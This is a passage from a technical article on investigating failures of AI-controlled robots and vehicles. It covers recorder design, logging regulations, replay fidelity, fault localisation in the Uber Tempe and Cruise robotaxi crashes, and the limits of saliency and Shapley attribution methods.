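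*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA has stepped up another Tesla investigation, into crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. It could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Pedal records can show only that the driver did not react in time. To find out why there was no alert, investigators would need the camera frames and any estimate of visibility the software made from them.

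### The ethical black box

The UN's vehicle rules do not cover robots in warehouses, hospitals or homes. For robots that work among people, Winfield and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", which logs sensor data, actuator data and decisions with the date and time, and ideally the reasons for the decisions. They call it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They concede that a robot that consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule.

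Their draft standard defines three types of record. The first identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, the second indexes the log, and the third holds operational data, including camera frames, sound clips, battery level and the robot's decisions. It has separate fields for the position the software commanded for each actuator and the position the actuator reached, so an investigator can tell a bad command from an actuator that failed to carry out its command. The draft also logs the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, because the two may differ.

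When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The worked example in the draft has 400 records. A robot that wrote one record a second to storage of that size would keep less than seven minutes of data, so an employee who put it back to work after an accident would soon erase the evidence without meaning to.

The draft also makes nearly every operational field optional, so a record with little more than the time and a checksum would comply. The checksum is a number calculated from the rest of the record, so it no longer matches if the record changes. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic type, which detects accidental damage but not tampering, since anyone who edits a record can recalculate the number. This is a problem if the manufacturer holds the box and expects a lawsuit.

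### Two events in one log

Winfield and colleagues tested such a recorder in the mock exoskeleton accident they staged in February 2024. Only the volunteer playing Paul, the wearer, knew the whole script. The others knew only their own roles, so that the accident would be new to them when it happened. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only the type of robot involved.

The exoskeleton sent 12 values to a laptop each second. Four were readings from muscle sensors on the biceps and triceps of each arm, two were decision signals that controlled when the elbow motors moved, and six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a minor fault kept the muscle readings out of the log.

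Their absence made little difference to identifying the power cut. The investigators' high confidence was justified because position, torque and temperature do not all drop to zero together in working equipment, whereas a single zero might come from a broken sensor. The loss of power also lasted, so one reading a second was enough to show it. The log could not show why the power had failed. For safety, the organisers had disconnected the power while Paul was not moving a box, so the finding that it failed in the middle of a lift must have come from the witnesses.

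The missing muscle readings mattered much more for the scuffle. The log showed the exoskeleton's arms at rest, but without those readings the investigators could not check whether Paul had tensed his own arms to push. Winfield and colleagues attribute the investigators' low confidence to this gap, but there are two more reasons for caution. A shove can last less than a second, so it could fall between log entries. The log also covered only the elbows, and Paul could have pushed from the shoulder with his arms held stiff.

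The investigators recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail. A similar warning for the recorder would make sense, because its failure could otherwise go unnoticed until someone needs the log.

### Duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the records must make it possible to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 covers keeping the logs. For most products, Article 12 states what the records are for but lets the provider choose which data to log. A robot maker could argue that a list of detected objects is enough, but an investigator studying why the robot failed to detect a person would disagree. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own approval laws instead.

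Aviation has the more detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that a pilot or controller needs during operation from what it calls "development and post-ops explainability", which serves developers, certifiers and safety investigators. Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, a company seeking approval should identify who needs explanations and what each of them needs, then choose suitable methods for explaining the model as a whole or individual outputs. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. It should also record the data investigators and others need to explain, after the flight, how it behaved and how it interacted with the people using it.

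This approach starts from the questions investigators will ask and works back to the data. For a camera system that helps a pilot land, it would mean deciding before certification whether an investigator will need the images, the estimated position of the runway, or the system's confidence in that estimate. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, opened for consultation in November 2025, would turn the guidance into detailed specifications, with accepted ways of showing compliance. The text is general, and EASA planned to adapt it to each branch of aviation later.

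### Which evidence disappears first

Even a well-designed recorder captures only some of the evidence, and the rest disappears at very different speeds. Forensic specialists who examine ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, which means that they collect whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems. They had online assistants in mind, but most of it carries over to a robot:

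1. The AI processor's memory, which holds the network's internal signals and may be overwritten within a single request.
2. The complete input assembled for the model. For a robot, this would be the latest frames and readings after preprocessing.
3. Messages in transit over a network.
4. The main memory of the computer that runs the model.
5. Logs, if anyone switched logging on.
6. Stores of documents that an assistant consults. The nearest thing in a robot is the map it keeps updating.
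7. Saved records of the system's past actions, and its long-term memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developers produced the model.

Their rule is to collect the most volatile accessible evidence first, however valuable the durable evidence may be. In practice, investigators can recover little of the most volatile evidence after an accident. Recovering the network's internal signals usually requires equipment installed beforehand, and few tools can interpret an AI program's data in a copy of main memory.

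Switching the robot off destroys the first four items, but leaving it on may overwrite the log. Investigators can do little with the memory, so they will usually do better to stop the robot from working, copy the log and only then cut the power. An automatic update can also replace the robot's copy of the weights overnight unless someone has disconnected the robot from the network, so the weights can be less durable than their place on the list suggests.

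### Why a replay may not match

An engineer who has the frames and the weights may still get a replay that differs from what happened in the warehouse. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list preprocessing as one cause, and it is easy to overlook. An update that crops the image differently can change the output even if the weights stay the same. A planner that tries random paths may pick a different one each time unless the log includes the random seed.

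The same software and seed can produce different results on different hardware. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Rearranged as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, it comes to 1. A network adds up millions of products, and different processors may add them in different orders.

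The errors are usually far smaller than in this example. They grow when the robot runs a version of the model that stores its weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and power, while the laboratory runs the 32-bit original. Most of the time this changes nothing important. But if the detection threshold is 0.7 and a possible person scores 0.698 on the robot and 0.702 in the laboratory, the robot misses a worker whom the laboratory model detects.

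Timing and compression can also make a replay differ from the original run. A busy onboard processor may skip frames, whereas a laboratory computer can process every frame, including those the robot's detector never received. If the robot saved compressed video, the replay lacks some of the fine detail in the original images.

Engineers can reduce these differences by replaying the frames on the robot's own computer, or an identical one, with the original timing. Logged intermediate values are most useful for checking whether the replay is close enough. If the worker's logged score is 0.6 for a full second and the replay produces about 0.6 for the same frames, the engineers have good grounds for using the replay to test other explanations. If the replay produces 0.9, the reconstruction is missing something about the robot's software, hardware or input, and they have to find it first. Without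 logged scores, they could easily mistake a replay in which the robot stops in time for proof that the detector was working.

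## Reconstructing the event and locating the component that failed

Once investigators have the records and a replay they can trust, they can look for the component that failed. In a modular system this takes four steps:

1. Put all the logs on one clock.
2. Compare each stage's output with what was really there.
3. Find the earliest stage whose output was wrong.
4. Replace that output with the correct value, rerun the later stages, and see whether the product would have behaved safely.

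Small timing errors matter because a car at 45 mph travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the clocks in the camera and the brake controller differ, the log may show the car braking for a pedestrian before the camera detected her. Investigators usually align the logs on an event that all of them recorded, such as the jolt of the impact, and measure time from there. To locate the component that failed, they need evidence from outside the stage they are checking, such as a warehouse's ceiling video or the raw images.

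Suppose the ceiling video shows the crouching worker 4 metres ahead of the robot, while the robot's object list stays empty until he is half a metre away. Perception is the earliest stage with a wrong output. An engineer then adds him to the object list at 4 metres and reruns prediction and planning. If the simulated robot stops, a correct detection would have prevented the collision. If it still hits him, a later stage also has a fault, and a better detector alone would not have prevented the collision.

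The stage that looks most abnormal may only be reacting to an earlier error. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, that kept a car behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. A faulty filter in the prediction software had thrown out the correct forecast. The planner seemed to be at fault, but its output was reasonable given the incorrect forecast it received, in which the other vehicle would get in the way.

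Their tool, HINT, automates the search. Language-model agents suggest which module is faulty and check whether its output follows from its inputs, fits what the later modules did and makes sense on the map. They then judge whether the anomaly is the source of the failure, a knock-on effect, an attempt to compensate or a coincidence. HINT picked the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs. When the researchers removed its reconstruction of the traffic scene, leaving only numerical traces and automatic monitor readings, it got three right.

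Nine bugs is a small sample. All the tests ran in simulation, and the failures appeared within 5 seconds of the faulty behaviour. HINT also needs the source code and looks for faults only there, so it cannot trace a failure to a gap in the training data.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. At the investigators' request, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. From this they built the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), condensed here:

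| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
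| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
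| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

Detection worked, since the radar picked up the woman when she was about 350 feet away. The labels were the first wrong output, but they mattered mainly because of a rule in the next stage. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it would normally expect a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object with no recorded movement. When the new label was "other", she had no goal either, so the software treated her as stationary. For four seconds it forecast that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

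Even if the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it was not designed to assign that goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured movement, but only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

The last failure on the timeline was in braking. The software defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually and would not brake hard to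 make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation suggests that the car would still have hit the pedestrian without the one-second suppression of braking, even though that looks like the worst decision in the log. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking immediately, within its limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 22 mph. The system had already lost most of the available time to wrong forecasts before the emergency began.

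The investigators did not need an explainability method for any of this. They compared the labels and forecasts with where the woman was, and Uber's engineers explained the rules connecting labels and forecasts. The log also showed that the car had begun to slow before the emergency for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone with only a record of the car's speed might have concluded that it was responding to the woman.

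It remained unclear why the label kept changing. Finding out would have required examining the classifier itself, but Uber could repair the software without knowing. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and to stop suppressing braking.

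Two companies then tested what would have happened with different software. Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software and reported that it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included all of these changes and others, so the test supports the package as a whole but doesn't show which change was needed.

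Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking active, which in the real car switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Across 20 variations of the woman's movement, the braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road. The car was also travelling at slightly over 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and Volvo's system was designed to work for pedestrians only up to 43 mph.

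Both companies had a stake in the results. The NTSB could check part of Uber's data against Volvo's own recorders, and the two sets of data matched on how the car had moved. Volvo's recorders held no data on the labels and forecasts, so the investigators relied on Uber for those.

### From the failed stage to the probable cause

The board nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. Uber expected the unfinished software it was testing to fail, and the operator was there to catch the failures, so a reconstruction of the software alone would have left her out.

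The investigators checked the operator's role in the same way as the software's. She said she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before. A police officer later drove the same car towards a colleague standing with a bicycle at the site and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

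The board then asked why nobody had corrected the operator's behaviour, and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Its cameras could have revealed her phone use, but it rarely checked the video, and the board found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager. Its operators trained to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks and routinely met them on test drives, yet the software was not designed to account for them. The board also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

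The log was enough to establish what the car did, but the ranking of causes was a judgement about who should have prevented the consequences. The choice between the operator and the company's management does not depend on any further fact about the software. Someone could reasonably argue that the board gave the operator too much prominence, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and the board itself called her distraction a typical effect of automation.

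### The robotaxi that moved again

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical root cause, and filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

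Exponent's engineers interviewed Cruise staff, inspected the car and spent several days at the company going through the log frame by frame. They used Webviz, Cruise's own tool for showing camera images next to what the software perceived, predicted and planned. They aligned the camera views, set time zero at the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian, and timed the events around it to a hundredth of a second. They found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. What they found was a chain of wrong conclusions:

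1. The software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. After that it recognised her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before contact because something was occupying the space ahead.
2. When the car sensed a collision, the software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side had been hit. The lidars (laser distance sensors) that supplied this position could see little of her except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
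3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the rules called for a less drastic response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The robotaxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second before pulling away, and it reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

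The pedestrian's label had been flickering, as it had in Tempe, but Exponent also ruled this out as the reason the car drove on. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a person, so replacing the flickering label with "pedestrian" would have led to the same response. Using the pedestrian's correct position would have led to an emergency stop.

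Exponent called the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. But it also reported that with a correct map, the software would have determined that the car was already in an acceptable place, so correcting either error might have kept the car stationary. Calling one the root cause therefore looks like a judgement about which error mattered more. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and, according to NHTSA, stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same crash.

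The first impact is more contentious. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the Nissan hit her more than 2 seconds before that deadline.

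Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reads the same evidence more critically. He points out that Cruise's robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It also behaved as if it had lost track of her just after another car hit her a few feet away. Exponent compared the robotaxi with human drivers, who would probably not have reacted in time, but the robotaxi industry advertises reactions faster than a human's.

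Koopman's criticism shows a limit of comparing outputs stage by stage. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were correct and consistent with a collision between them. The software checked these forecasts only for conflicts with the automated vehicle's own path, so no stage was responsible for detecting that one road user was about to hit another. To find a missing stage, investigators have to work out what a safe system would have done, which the log does not record.

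Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. The public copy has whole pages blacked out in the chapters on the robotaxi's collision and later movement. It still lays out the argument that a misplaced track led to the wrong response, but readers cannot examine the track itself.

### When there are no stages to compare

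Cruise's forecasts came from a trained network, and the published part of the analysis reports what the network predicted but not why. In an end-to-end system, this difficulty extends to every step from sensor data to planned path. If the Tempe car had used a single network, its log would have held sensor data and a series of planned paths that did not account for the woman. The investigators could not have told whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and predicted that she would stand still. They would also have had no label or forecast to correct before rerunning the system. They could still have found the rule that suppressed braking for one second if engineers had written it as ordinary code outside the network.

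Some developers get back part of the record by adding auxiliary outputs, such as a list of objects. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the usual form of the training objective:

L = L_perception + β L_planning

Training reduces the total error L, the sum of errors about the scene and errors in the path, with β setting how much the path counts. The paper calls the resulting outputs "indispensable for diagnosing system failures". But L falls when the network identifies objects or predicts the path more accurately, and nothing in the formula requires the path to depend on the objects. A display could therefore show a pedestrian who had no influence on the steering or brakes.

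Driving scores don't show whether the pedestrian on the display influenced the car's plan. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), a planner called TransFuser scored 83.6 when it also learned to identify objects and 82.6 when it did not. The network can evidently plan almost as well without the object list, but it may still use the list when it has one. A match between the display and the car's behavior is also weak evidence of influence. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that the weather, road layout or traffic density can affect both what the system perceives and what it plans. A car might slow down at busy junctions, where its display usually shows pedestrians, without responding to any of them.

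Experiments have found networks that detect a hazard and still drive into it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a vision-language driving model on pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle was present. A simple classifier identified the scenes with the obstacle from the model's internal signals. Yet with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, every planned path ran into the space it occupied. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late. In real scenes, the planned distance followed the car's current speed much more closely than it followed the distance to the obstacle. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned speed far more than blanking out the cameras did.

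An earlier study of similar models, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), found that their plans barely depended on the images. These are research models, and products may behave differently. Still, if a car's display showed a pedestrian whom the car then hit, investigators have to show that the displayed object could affect the plan before they conclude that perception worked and planning was at fault.

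One way to do so is to change the network's internal signals and see whether its plan changes, which is the nearest equivalent to substituting a correct value between stages. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each read one fact from a network's internal signals, to read where a nearby vehicle would be 1 to 4 seconds later and where the network's own car was heading. In simulated near-collisions, the dangerous vehicle often showed up in the signals too late. When the researchers altered the signals to correct a wrong forecast, the car's plan often shifted towards a safer path.

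A result like this would suggest that the late forecast contributed to the crash. This evidence is weaker than the equivalent test on a modular system, because the researchers read the new plan with another probe and did not let the altered network drive. The policies they tested also received the positions of other vehicles as input, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a network that starts from camera images.

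Developers can also add a readable stage after the network. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) pairs an end-to-end planner with a separate model that writes down facts about the scene, such as the state of the traffic light and how much of the road ahead is free. Ordinary rules then remove or shorten any proposed path that conflicts with those facts. The limit based on free road helped mainly where the planner was already failing and made its driving worse elsewhere. However, investigators can trace every intervention to a stated fact, check that fact against the images and rerun the rules with a corrected one, though they still have no explanation for the path the network originally proposed.

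## Attributing a wrong output to parts of the input

Investigators who have traced a failure to perception still have to find out which parts of the image led to it. The frame in which the robot's detector gave the crouching worker a score of 0.6 also shows a strip of sunlight, some racking and tape on the floor, and any of these may have lowered the score. If a model misreads a chest X-ray, investigators would want to know whether it relied on the lungs or on something irrelevant, such as the code a hospital stamps in the corner of its images.

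Models can learn shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found them in classifiers for COVID-19 and pneumonia. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), other medical models have used chest drains, surgeons' marks on skin and the make of an MRI scanner as shortcuts.

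People usually view feature attribution scores as a heat map (or saliency map) laid over the image. An investigator hopes the map will highlight the hospital's code or the strip of sunlight. The three main families of methods measure different things.

### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

Gradient methods work backwards through the network to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient. It can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a patch rises from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 0.8, the gradient is 0, even though the score would have been 0 if the patch had been black.

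Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, deals with this by comparing the image with a baseline, often a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the score, x is the image, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. For the bright patch, the gradient is 2 over the first 62.5% of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1.25 and the attribution is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The attributions for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

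With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the same patch gets (0.8 − 0.5) × 0 = 0. A black baseline causes a different problem, because any black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no attribution, regardless of how the model uses it. If the worker wore black trousers, his legs would be missing from the map even if the detector had relied on them.

Occlusion methods cover part of the image, run the model again and record how much the score changes. LIME, a popular variant, covers many random combinations of regions and fits a linear formula to the results. In both, the baseline is whatever covers the region. A grey square on a person's chest is unlike anything in the training images, so the score may fall because of the square rather than because the chest is hidden. Occlusion can also miss redundant cues. If the head and the legs are each enough for a detection, covering only one of them changes nothing.

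Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the players are regions. The method adds the regions one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each region makes when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that excludes region i, n is the number of regions, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible.

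Take the worker's head, his body and the glare on the floor beside him. The score is 0.10 when none of them is visible, 0.40 with the head alone, 0.30 with the body alone and 0.10 with the glare alone. Adding glare to just the head or just the body changes nothing. The head and body together score 0.78, but the glare washes out the outline between them and brings the score down to 0.60. The six possible orders give:

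| Order of arrival | Head | Body | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, glare | +0.30 | +0.38 | −0.18 |
| Head, glare, body | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Body, head, glare | +0.48 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| Body, glare, head | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Glare, head, body | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Glare, body, head | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.33** | **+0.23** | **−0.06** |

The three Shapley values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. Covering only the glare in the actual frame raises the score by 0.18 to 0.78, which is above the threshold of 0.7. But someone who read the glare's Shapley value of −0.06 as the effect of removing it would expect a score of 0.66 and wrongly conclude that the robot would have missed the worker anyway. The 0.18 and the −0.06 are both correct and come from the same eight runs of the model.

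The example also leaves "not visible" undefined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of definition as often the most consequential one in Shapley methods. One option is to fill the missing regions with reference values, and another is to average over images that match the visible regions. The two agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph never are.

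| Method | What the number measures | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect on the score of a tiny change to a pixel | No baseline |
| Integrated gradients | A pixel's share of the difference from the baseline's score | The baseline image |
| Occlusion | Effect of hiding one region and leaving the rest | What to cover it with |
| Shapley values | A region's average effect over all orders of arrival | What replaces the missing regions |

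The user also has to choose which output to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps for a single output from contrastive maps, which are meant to show why the model gave one output rather than another. If a car misclassified a pedestrian as a signpost, the investigator probably needs a contrastive map, because the evidence for "signpost" may be much the same as the evidence for any upright object.

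### When the detector reports nothing

Unlike a misread scan, which leaves a wrong output to explain, a missed pedestrian is absent from the list of detected objects. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that a gradient method then has no output to start from.

Detectors typically generate many candidate boxes, then discard those with low scores and those that overlap a better box. One way to explain a missed object is to explain the discarded candidate closest to it, as *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, does. For one missed motorcycle, the saliency map highlighted the tank and the right throttle. The detector had therefore responded to relevant parts of the motorcycle, but it had scored the motorcycle at only 0.13, against a threshold of 0.5.

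Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, D-RISE, uses occlusion and lets the investigator specify the detection that should have happened:

1. The investigator draws a box around the missed person and labels it "person".
2. The program creates 5,000 random masks on a coarse grid, each hiding about half of the image.
3. It runs the detector on every masked image and collects the candidate boxes.
4. It compares each candidate with the drawn box by their overlap, the similarity of their class probabilities and, if the detector reports one, its confidence that the box contains any object. It multiplies these numbers together and keeps the best match for each mask.
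5. It adds up the masks, weighting each by its best match. Regions that tended to be visible when the match was good come out bright.

In the warehouse, the ceiling video would show where to draw the box. If the matches improved whenever a mask hid the sunlight, the sunlit strip would appear dark on the resulting map. *BSED* (2023) serves a similar purpose by applying Shapley values to detectors, with negative values marking the regions that hindered a detection. It can distinguish a general lack of positive evidence from a negative contribution in one place. In the warehouse, the first pattern would fit a gap in the training data and the second would fit glare, though neither pattern would prove the cause.

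If no candidate comes close to the drawn box in any of the 5,000 runs, these methods will produce a map that is mostly noise. A heat map is also badly suited to showing some of the reasons a detector misses an object. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five mechanisms behind such misses, each a failure of a specific component inside the detector, and found that their proportions differed significantly between standard test images and robotics data. For example, the detector may have found the worker and then discarded his box as a duplicate of a colleague's. A log of the candidates before and after filtering would show this much more directly than a heat map.

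### Where the model was sensitive, and why it was wrong

If the map for the crouching worker is brightest over his folded legs, the legs may have been the detector's best evidence of a person, or they may have looked like a pallet. Even a signed map showing that the legs lowered the score would not reveal whether the training set had too few crouching people. No map would show that the threshold was set too high, because the software applies the threshold after the network produces the score.

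A threshold problem of this kind appeared in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network found 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the first hospital but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it reasonably well, so the threshold was most of the problem. An investigator could have spent a long time studying heat maps of the missed cases without discovering this.

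A map may also highlight the right object without explaining much. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trained a model to tell malignant from benign lung tumours with 86% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the tumours, which a doctor might find reassuring, but did not show which parts of a tumour the model had used. Some cues have no particular location. *Localising Shortcut Learning* cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. Highlighting a region of such an image is not much help, because people cannot see the cue there.

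### Tests with planted faults

Nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary network, so researchers plant a fault, check that the model has it, and see whether the heat maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with a network that told birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

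Most of the 15 methods tested highlighted the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map with all the weight on the background, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. The other two scored below 0.08. On a more lenient comparison, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

Other faults changed the maps much less. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images closely resembled the maps from a correctly trained network, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. When they replaced the weights in the upper layers of another network with random ones, several methods produced almost the same maps as before. Those methods would not help an investigator discover that a product had loaded damaged weights.

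In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in the background test, does not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

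The four attribution methods could pick out the tag when it was present. For hand X-rays, their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 in similarity to a map of the tag alone, but maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. The methods largely failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. When the images contained no planted cue, the maps did not clearly show that the model was faulty.

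An incident investigator has one advantage, since the recorded frame contains whatever triggered the failure, so the false alarms are the more worrying result. If an attribution map of the misread X-ray highlighted the tag, that would be weak evidence that the model had used it.

### What recent tests found

False alarms turned out to have a simple explanation, at least for some methods. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it did not appear. Networks that trained with the clue came to depend on it: their score for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was no longer informative. (The score is the AUROC,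 on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.)

The maps hardly reflected whether the network had learned to use the watermark. All five methods, which work backwards through the network, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in either case. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been a clue in training explained 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

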